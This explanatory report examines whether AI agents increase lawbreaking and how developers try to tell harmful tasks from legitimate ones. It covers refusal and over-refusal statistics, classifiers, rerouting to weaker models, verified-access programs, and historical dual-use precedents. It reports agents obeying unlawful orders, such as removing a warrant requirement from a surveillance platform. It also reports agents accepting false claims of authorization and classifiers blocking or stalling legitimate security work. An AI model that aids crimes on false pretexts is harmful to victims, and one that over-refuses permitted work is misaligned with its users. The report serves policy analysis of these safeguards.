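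O'Keefe et al. (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the user's interests on balance. Such an agent might still avoid minor offenses, much as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit. But it would have no selfish reason to betray its user for a lighter sentence, and the user might be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe et al. think that whether agents increase lawbreaking overall depends on how companies design them and how governments respond.

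The 42 percent of human helpers who cheated at dice were strangers who earned at most 50 cents for obeying. A criminal looks for accomplices who are likely to agree, offers them a share and may threaten them if they talk. For an established gang, losing the check that human accomplices provide may therefore matter less than the experiments suggest.

Delegating to an agent matters more when the person giving orders would otherwise need the help of people who never agreed to commit a crime. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers a president who orders soldiers to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers have a legal duty to refuse, and fear of prosecution gives them another reason, but an agent has no such fear. Ordinary officials provide a similar check on a smaller scale. When the consultant in Mali wanted the warrant requirement removed from part of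 the surveillance platform, Claude removed it, whereas a human programmer might have objected or told a journalist.

An agent can refuse too. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people often expect subordinates to question or override unlawful orders, and that developers ought to build similar limits into AI subordinates, although people disagree about what some of those limits should be. How often current agents refuse, and whether they can recognize a harmful task, are separate questions. Even if an agent refused dependably, its user could try a different one with almost no consequence, whereas asking a colleague to help with a fraud creates a witness, whatever the colleague answers. In Rivasseau's scenario, a chief executive refused by GPT-5.2 could have turned to any of the seven models that always obeyed.

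Agents are also badly placed to report a user's wrongdoing to anyone else. In some of the teams that Ozer and colleagues set up, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned this in at least 90 percent of its final reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87 percent, compared with 0 to 20 percent for the other models. But the reports went to the user, so they would not help the victim of a crime the user was committing.

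A developer could design agents to contact the police, but this would put innocent users at serious risk, since a dentist testing the practice's own network can look very much like someone breaking into it. It is more realistic for the company that runs the agent to detect crimes, because delegating to a machine can leave more evidence than a conversation between two people. However, criminals can avoid detection by the company if they use an open-weight model, and a company that reads transcripts to catch them also reads what everyone else writes.

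### Will people choose agents that refuse?

Honest agents can replace honest accomplices only if people use them. O'Keefe et al. expect strong demand for agents willing to break the law, partly because many ordinary people might not mind if their agents committed minor violations for them. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose a helper after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest helpers, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

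In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants were more willing to have an AI make sure that others followed moral rules than to have it make moral decisions. Some said this was because an AI has no ulterior motives. The same quality would make an AI a dependable accomplice, because an agent that wants nothing for itself has no reason to take a bribe or turn its user in.

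Ao and Wu (2026) argue in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that demand for moral agents could disappear even if people value them at first. In their mathematical model, two people meet at random and each can cooperate or cheat. In their example, both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. The rest are "conditional cooperators", who gain extra satisfaction worth 3 when both cooperate, but cheat if they expect the other person to cheat.

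Suppose that 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, but nobody can tell who they are. Trusting a stranger is worthwhile for them only if they make up at least half of the population, so everyone cheats and earns 1. Now suppose that some people start using a moral AI that cannot cheat, and everyone can see who uses it. A conditional cooperator who meets one of these users can safely cooperate.

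Adopting the moral AI has a benefit and a cost. A conditional cooperator gains 5 on meeting another one who hasn't adopted it, because they now cooperate (worth 3 + 3) instead of both cheating (worth 1). The same person loses 1 on meeting someone selfish, who will take advantage. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population and a is the share of them who adopt the moral AI, adoption settles where the two balance:

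5x(1 − a) = 1 − x

When x is 40 percent, a is 70 percent. Conditional cooperators then earn about 1.3 on average, not counting their extra satisfaction, and selfish people earn about 2.1. Both do better than before, but selfish people earn more because they can exploit people whose agents have to cooperate. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls toward one in six, at which point nobody wants the moral AI, everyone cheats again, and fewer cooperative people are left than at the start.

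The argument depends on strong assumptions. The moral AI has to cooperate even with someone who is obviously about to cheat, whereas a real agent that refuses to commit fraud can still protect its user from fraud. The model also has no courts or police to make cheating less profitable. The decline stops sooner if people can't always see which AI someone uses, but it goes further if the AI occasionally lets its user cheat.

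If people are free to refuse a deal, however, everyone, including selfish people, may adopt the moral AI because nobody will do business with them otherwise, and cooperative people no longer lose out. Ao and Wu show that this outcome is possible but not guaranteed, since other stable outcomes still favor selfish people. An insurer might try something similar by accepting claims only from agents it trusts not to file false ones. That could keep the dentist honest, but it would not stop the stranger from stealing the patient records, because the theft doesn't require anyone's agreement.

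## Can a harmful task be told from a legitimate one?

A dentist and a stranger can send an agent the same request to find and list the weak points in the dental practice's network. Whether the request is legitimate or harmful depends on who owns the network and what the user will do with the list, and the request contains neither fact. The stranger can also claim to own the practice as easily as the dentist can. An extortionist who used Claude Code told it a similar lie.

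Watching the agent's individual steps isn't enough to tell whether a task is harmful either. To inspect the network, the agent finds out which devices are on it, checks what software each one runs and looks up whether that software has known flaws. Technicians do this routinely, so each step looks harmless on its own, even if the agent is helping to prepare a theft. Conversely, a careful, legitimate inspection may include testing whether a weak point lets someone in, and that step on its own looks like a break-in.

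The purpose often becomes clear only afterward. A user who next asks for help updating the practice's computers is probably the dentist, and one who asks for a ransom note is not, but by then the records may be gone. Developers therefore combine several checks that draw on different information:

| Check | Information it uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The request, the conversation, the results of the agent's actions | Whether the user is telling the truth |
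| Automatic classifiers | The subject and technique of each request | Who is asking, and why |
| Review of an account's conduct | Patterns over many requests | Work done through other accounts or other companies' models |
| Checks on the user | Identity, employer, line of work | What the user does with a particular task |

### What models refuse

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports how well this works for agents. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave the model 61 coding requests that broke the company's rules, such as writing malicious software or a program to monitor someone without consent, and 61 sensitive or harmless requests that it wanted the model to carry out. It ran each request ten times. A separate test used 112 harmful tasks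 for an agent operating a computer, including surveillance and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters it adds to its products.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
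| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Over-refusal is now rare in this test, at no more than 3.1 percent for any of the models. The coding results also suggest a trade-off, since Opus 5 completed the most permitted requests and refused the fewest malicious ones. Anthropic similarly found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. The trade-off isn't fixed, however, because Opus 5 was the strictest model on the computer-use tasks. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is also only about four of the 61 malicious requests, so a different set of requests could easily change the ranking.

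A bigger limitation is that the wording of the test requests largely reveals whether they are harmful. The permitted set includes scanning a network and testing a website for weaknesses. The dentist and the stranger make the same request, which belongs in that set, so a model that helped the stranger would be scored as succeeding. The figures therefore measure how well models recognize openly harmful requests, but are weak evidence of how well they recognize harmful users. The Iranian surveillance units fit this pattern, since Claude refused them mainly when they were open about their aims.

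A model can ask the user what a task is for. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to do this before starting, which gives honest users a chance to explain and may deter people acting on impulse. A determined thief will lie, though, and Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A model that rejected every unverifiable claim would be little better, because the dentist can't prove ownership in a conversation.

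Some requests can be split into a useful part and a dangerous part. When a tester asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well in real life. The dentist's request can't be split this way, because the list of weak points is both useful and dangerous.

### Classifiers and weaker models

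Developers add classifiers, separate systems that sort requests by how risky they look. Anthropic's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the safeguards use both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training examples toward long agent tasks because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

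Since classifiers can't establish a user's purpose, Anthropic has them block techniques that help attackers more than defenders. For example, anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because people who have the source code are usually its developers. The classifiers block the same search in compiled software, the form customers receive, because outsiders are more likely to need it. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled software for flaws. The dentist, who bought the practice's appointment software without seeing its source code, could be one of them.

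In Anthropic's own test, the classifiers got the maximum score for catching harmful examples. Anthropic chose both the categories and the examples, so it can't learn much from this score about harmful requests it hasn't thought of. It describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

A developer can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. On most of its products, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the earlier Fable 5 could be set either to refuse these requests or to hand them over, and that users received a message when the weaker model responded. OpenAI used the same approach earlier that year, and its *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2.

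Rerouting limits how much a new model adds to what people could already do with older ones. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic concludes that it provides no uplift over the older model. But the older model isn't harmless. Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line, was one of those that solved every challenge in RAND's retest, so Opus 4.8 could probably find a way into a poorly protected dental practice if its own safeguards didn't prevent it.

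Legitimate users lose those abilities too. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate varies widely between kinds of work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the weaker Opus 4.8 took over every time.

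The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The models differ only in their safeguards, which can reroute requests to a fallback model, and the tasks did not involve hacking. Paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests was on the fallback model. If those attacks were attempts to hijack the agent, rerouting may make an agent easier to hijack as well as less capable.

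Developers can block fewer legitimate requests by defining prohibited tasks more narrowly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. By then, Fable 5 sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes repeated adjustments to avoid blocking permitted content or missing prohibited content. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had prevented little harm.

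Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a blocked request that the classifier was not supposed to block. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some harmless and borderline work to leave a margin for error. If a rule against risky dual-use work stops the dentist, the block is intended and doesn't count as a false positive, so the dentist could still be blocked even if the false-positive rate fell to zero.

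### An illustration: why most flagged tasks are legitimate

Suppose that people give an agent 1,000,000 tasks and that 0.1 percent of them are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when harm is rare:

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
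| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the flagged tasks are harmful, even though the filter is right about 99 percent of the time. Legitimate tasks are so much more common that 1 percent of them far outnumber nearly all the harmful ones. In general, if p is the share of tasks that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of legitimate tasks that it flags by mistake, then

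share of flagged tasks that are harmful = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching more harmful tasks hardly changes the share of flagged tasks that are harmful. If the filter caught 99 percent of harmful tasks, that share would still be about 9 percent. Wrongly flagging fewer harmless tasks raises it much more. A filter that caught 90 percent of harmful tasks but wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others would flag 1,899 tasks, 47 percent of them harmful. It would also let through 50 more harmful tasks.

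Blocking everything the original filter flags would stop about ten and a half legitimate tasks for each harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful tasks were attempts to make a biological weapon, since one success could kill many people. It is harder to justify for requests to check a small network, because some of the people turned away will leave real weaknesses unfixed. Rerouting is a middle option, because legitimate users still get an answer, though a worse one.

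Human reviewers could spare most of the legitimate users, but at ten minutes per task, reviewing all 10,940 would take about 1,800 hours, nearly a year's work for one person. The agent could also finish a harmful task before anyone looked at it. Making the agent wait for review would prevent this, but a wait of several days is much like a refusal. Review is therefore better suited to deciding whether to suspend an account than to stopping a fast attack.

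In a two-stage system, a second automatic filter can do some of the reviewers' work. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 percent of the tasks that both flagged would be harmful. But their mistakes will overlap, because both filters examine the same conversation. If the first wrongly flags the dentist's request as an attack, the second may well do the same. Better results require different information, such as the user's identity or other activity.

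### What an account does over time

A dentist who inspects one network once a year looks quite different from someone who inspects fifty in a week. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring for signs of suspicious activity when customers use its specialized security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, through its programming interface. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access while it reviews the activity. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no rate. It acknowledges that the monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate research or defense. Customers can appeal to regain access before the seven-day period ends.

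Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. If that company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one user after human review and warnings. Without such identifiers, it may suspend the whole company. A dentist could then lose access to an agent because of what another customer of the same small software firm did. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's earlier guidance for its coding agent, said that OpenAI planned to check mostly individual requests rather than accounts, but its API rules still allow it to suspend users and organizations.

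Repeated flags can be much better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but less so for users whose legitimate work often sets off the filter. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of legitimate tasks at random, an honest user would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of collecting three or more flags in ten tasks. In practice, the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. A professional who tests networks will set off the filter day after day, while most people never will. A record of conduct therefore separates ordinary users from criminals fairly well, but not security professionals from criminals.

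Persistence after a refusal is also ambiguous. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that AI systems sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives users a reason to try again. In RAND's trial with chatbots, many participants doing authorized exercises tried again after a refusal.

Reviewing conduct requires a history, which a new account doesn't have. It also takes time, and the agent in RAND's retest finished each challenge in under an hour. And a developer can't review what someone does with another company's model. But delegation can help, because when a user hands one agent the whole job, the developer can see in a single record how the steps fit together. That record usually reveals more than a few chatbot questions about parts of a job that the user carries out elsewhere.

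### Verified access

Under verified access, developers check users' identity and purpose before relaxing safeguards for them. Anthropic uses this arrangement for its most capable models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

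Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current rules for security work. The program used to offer a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that it would include Mythos, and since October it has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
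| Intended users | Security staff, critical infrastructure operators, software maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive work | Teams with authority to test systems such as power grids |
| Work it opens up | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Authorized break-in tests and the tools for them | Break-in tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
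| Applicants | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence of skill and legitimacy, such as professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. It reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain off limits at every tier.

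An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning organizations away. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what an organization does, or may worry that a government could force the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected organizations can still use the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

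OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, adults can apply individually for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work, but Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments, is normally open only to organizations. Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that completed AISI's hardest test in every run, requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires further approval. Approved users still have to turn on the relaxed safeguards.

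The illustration helps explain why relaxed safeguards make sense for verified professionals. If only 1 in 10,000 of their tasks were harmful, the original filter would flag about 10,100 tasks in a million, of which 95, or less than 1 percent, would be harmful. Nearly all of the flags would interrupt people defending networks.

Identity checks make mistakes too. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic's program accepted them immediately, but that OpenAI's program rejected them even though they had passed its ID check, and OpenAI's support staff could do nothing. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

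A check on the person doesn't show whose network they are testing. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approved each test in advance. OpenAI warns that its approval does not set the scope of a customer's work, and advises customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each action against the approved scope. A dishonest professional with a valid ID could still use an agent to attack a former employer's network.

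### Can the dentist get in?

Verified access may exclude the people who gain most from delegation. The dentist doesn't regularly do security work, so they would have little to describe on Anthropic's form. Defense Access also wouldn't cover a full break-in test, and the practice has no testing team that could apply for Red Team Access. Professionals who qualify already have the skills, so access adds less to their ability to do harm, but they also need the help least.

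Anthropic replies that most everyday security work doesn't require verification. Anyone can ask its general models to review code, fix known problems or sort through security alerts. For the dentist, a list of computers that need updating may well be more useful than an expert break-in test.

An approved firm can also use Claude to inspect its customers' networks. Anthropic calls this a managed service and requires the firm's staff to review the results before the customer receives them. The dentist would benefit without direct access to the model, but would have to pay for the service. Anthropic now also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't give the model their own instructions. Such a product could serve many small practices at low cost. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak customers extend their access to others, though it has a separate program for partners.

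Developers could also verify that a user controls the network instead of verifying the person. When customers link a cloud account to Anthropic's program, they run a command that proves they administer the account. A similar test might let the dentist show control of the practice's network without any security credentials. It would stop a stranger who had no access, but not one who had already taken over an administrator's account. It would also fail for systems that another company runs for the practice, which the dentist uses but may have no right to test.

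### Privacy and stolen accounts

Reviewing conduct requires keeping records of it. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models that are at least as capable, to deal with malicious activity. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the retention is mandatory for all traffic and warns that safety monitoring could now make it easier for the government to see that traffic. Some of the outside testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* withheld their own prompts because of the policy. A dentist has more reason to hesitate than those testers, since an agent that inspects the practice's network may come across patients' records.

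The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention and by default lets people review automated safety flags. Some organizations have exemptions, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new privacy safeguards for business users. These measures address much of the objection for a large company with its own lawyers and cloud storage, but less of it for a small practice.

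Under its rules, OpenAI may also immediately block individual suspicious requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain. This privacy protection leaves OpenAI with less history to examine, so it has to rely more on each request, and the dentist and the stranger are hardest to tell apart from a single request.

Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least once every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys for that tier on December 15, 2026. The ShinyHunters affiliates would have lost their stolen key sooner under the seven-day rule, but an agent can still do a lot of damage in a week. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to internet addresses that the customer has listed, which makes a copied key much less useful elsewhere.

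None of these checks applies to someone running an open-weight model on their own machine. Rescorla considers safeguards modestly effective for models that people reach through a developer's service, but thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. Rescorla advises concentrating on the consequences of such misuse, which for the dentist means fixing the weak points before a stranger's agent finds them.

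## How were earlier dual-use technologies governed, and what followed?

A company can verify users and review their accounts only if it runs the agent and can see what people do with it. Governments and companies also had to find somewhere to apply controls to earlier dual-use technologies. They restricted exports, recorded who bought a product, or built limits into the product itself. Some of these measures lasted for decades, while others mainly inconvenienced honest users.

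### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It can protect a dentist's patient records or hide a criminal's plans. Governments and armies had modern encryption almost to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public key cryptography, a method that lets people communicate securely even if they have never met.

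The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to slow the spread of cryptography. It failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, according to Vermeer's RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). It then warned an engineering society that a symposium on the subject would violate arms export rules, and Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics instead, and they agreed to a limited security review of research. Vermeer attributes the early success of controls on cryptography to this agreement.

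As companies began to need encryption for email and online payments, the US government concentrated on controlling exports. Until 1996 it classed encryption products as munitions and usually refused to license exports with keys longer than 40 bits (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key. The limit let American companies sell abroad only encryption that the NSA could probably break.

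Export rules are hard to apply to something that people can print in a book. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a textbook containing encryption code. The State Department allowed the book but not a disk with the same code. The Justice Department investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained PGP, his free encryption program, although people had uploaded it only to American sites.

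In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption but let the police listen in. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police with legal authorization could get both halves. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough devices that others would adopt it too. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were positive. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one product whose keys the government held. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking police access, and the proposal soon collapsed.

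The United States loosened its export controls on encryption in stages between 1996 and 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption products of any strength to individuals and firms, in most cases after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a license unless the product was a retail one, and the embargo on seven countries remained. Anyone who published free source code only had to email the bureau a copy or the web address. That October, the bureau dropped a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

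Researchers disagree about whether the controls had worked by then. Kehl and colleagues think they achieved little, since more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products by 1999. They wrote for the Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for strong encryption. Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who probably worried the security agencies most, got it anyway. These views are compatible, because a control on easily copied software can keep it from millions of people for years without stopping the few who seek it out.

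The controls also made honest users less safe. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions of a product, so some Americans got the weak export version. Parts of the weak system remained in other software long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers force modern connections to use export-grade keys. A 1998 forecast that the controls would cost American industry $35 billion to $95 billion over five years is less useful as evidence, because the government removed most of the controls before the five years were up.

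The closest parallel for agents is a rule that denies the public any help with security. A criminal who wants that help badly enough may find an unrestricted model, but a dentist who wants to secure an office network probably won't look for one and will leave the network as it is.

### Software that packaged a hacker's skill

Security-testing software is a closer precedent for agents than encryption, because it lets people use expertise they don't have, including expertise that could help them break into a computer. In April 1995 the programmer Dan Farmer and a colleague released SATAN, a free program that searched a network for known weaknesses. According to *What SATAN Is* (1995), the program reported problems without exploiting them and included a tutorial on how to fix each one. People without security training may want similar help from an agent.

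The Independent reported that an industry newspaper had likened the release of SATAN to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, gave him an ultimatum, and he lost his job. People downloaded tens of thousands of copies within two days, but Time's *The Devil in the Network* found no wave of attacks by the end of the week. A few days were too short to show whether attacks would follow, and Time noted that many hackers may not have owned the powerful machines SATAN needed. Bill Cheswick, a security researcher at Bell Laboratories, argued that criminals already had such tools and that defenders had much more trouble getting them.

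HD Moore created Metasploit in 2003. It went further than SATAN by including exploits, which are ready-made programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. It had about 900 exploits by 2012, according to Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012). Criminals had been the main people with access to exploits, and Moore wanted defenders to have the same access.

Moore told the security company Rapid7 (2019) that in the early days people didn't consider Metasploit safe to use, or in many cases legal. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* notes that some countries outlawed tools of this kind. Metasploit had about 33,000 users when Rapid7 bought it in 2009, and it later became a standard tool for security professionals. The *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (2007) aimed to measure attacks by people with no expertise. It looked for traces of Metasploit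 because security specialists agreed that it was the tool such people would use.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* offers some evidence on whether publishing exploits does more harm than good. It covers flaws disclosed between 2017 and 2020, using data on 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organizations. When an exploit came out before the fix, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organizations also took about 10 days longer to fix these flaws, contrary to the argument by supporters of early publication that it leads to faster fixes. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with published exploits saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation as those without.

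Publication probably didn't cause all of that difference. People write exploits for flaws that are worth exploiting, so many of these flaws would have attracted more attacks anyway. The figures also leave out break-ins that defenders prevented by using a published exploit to find a weak point. But they seriously weaken the claim that publishing attack tools helps defenders by making them act faster.

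A Metasploit user still had to choose a suitable exploit, adapt it to the target and work out why it had failed. Agents can now do all of this, as RAND's retest with Claude Code showed. Cheswick's argument is therefore weaker for agents than it was for SATAN, because although skilled criminals may already have the tools, the unskilled stranger who wants the dentist's records has never been able to use them.

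### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is software that simulates an intruder already inside a network so that security teams can practice finding one. Its maker, Fortra, checks who its customers are before selling to them, an early example of verified access. Criminals got around the checks by using pirated copies, mostly of older versions, to spread ransomware, including in healthcare.

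Fortra could not switch off pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, but the tool needs servers to control infected computers, and outsiders can sometimes find them. In 2023 Fortra joined Microsoft and a healthcare security group to take these servers offline. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* explains that a court order allowed them to notify internet providers and emergency response teams, which helped take the servers down. In July 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led an operation that flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and providers took down 593 of them (86 percent).

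Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use fell by 80 percent over two years. However, Fortra is reporting on its own product and can count only the copies that someone notices. Some criminals may also have changed tools, in which case the drop did little to protect victims.

A stolen API key for a hosted agent is easier to deal with than a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, because the developer can stop the agent by cancelling the key. Misuse of an open-weight model is harder to stop because the developer has no key to cancel. Investigators can still look for the machines used in an attack, but taking them down leaves the model intact.

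### The attempt to define "intrusion software"

Governments also tried to control hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members agreed to control the systems that create, deliver and command "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. They wanted to restrict surveillance and espionage tools, but the wording covered much more.

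The United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register (2022). Many commenters warned that the rule would burden legitimate security work with licenses and could cripple research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that companies such as Symantec and FireEye thought the definition covered their own protective products, because those also change the code of a running system. The drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Developers now have the same difficulty with classifiers.

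Instead of adopting the rule, the US went back to the other members and negotiated changes, published in December 2017. The new text focused on software for "command and control" and exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, as well as software that only delivers ordinary updates. A draft of the resulting US rule drew only 12 comments. The rule took effect in March 2022, and the government made final adjustments that May. It covers the tools for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software and, apart from the exempt exchanges, the technology for developing it. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out that the rule does not control intrusion software itself.

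Exporters can send these items to most countries without a license, depending largely on who the customer is and what the exporter knows. For example, they need a license to sell to many government customers in certain countries, or to anyone when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's authorization. This test would distinguish the dentist from the stranger, which the 2013 wording could not do. According to the Federal Register, there were 980 shipments in 2020 in the product categories that already existed, and 120 of them would have needed a license under the new rule.

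The final version is much better than the first, but it took nearly nine years. Agents are improving so quickly that a rule written that slowly would probably describe agents nobody uses anymore. An exporter has little chance to learn about misuse after the sale, but a company that hosts an agent can watch the work as it happens, so the same "reason to know" test could require more of it.

### Made-to-order DNA and cold medicine

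Some dual-use technologies depend on a physical product, which gives sellers a chance to check the buyer. Biologists, for example, can order DNA online by sending a company the genetic sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of large suppliers, has committed to both checks since 2009.

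In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders has been mostly voluntary. The government published guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 White House framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. At the end of 2025 no federal law required every supplier to screen its orders, so a customer rejected by one supplier could try a less careful one.

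Voluntary rules sometimes hold, as they did in biology in the 1970s. Scientists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms paused some of their own experiments until they understood the dangers. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could continue. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community of researchers who shared norms and kept to a narrow set of safety problems. The community was much larger by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it.

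Like DNA suppliers, the companies that run the most capable agents are few enough to reach such an agreement, but the people who use agents or download open-weight models are too numerous. Vermeer notes that even many of those who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it.

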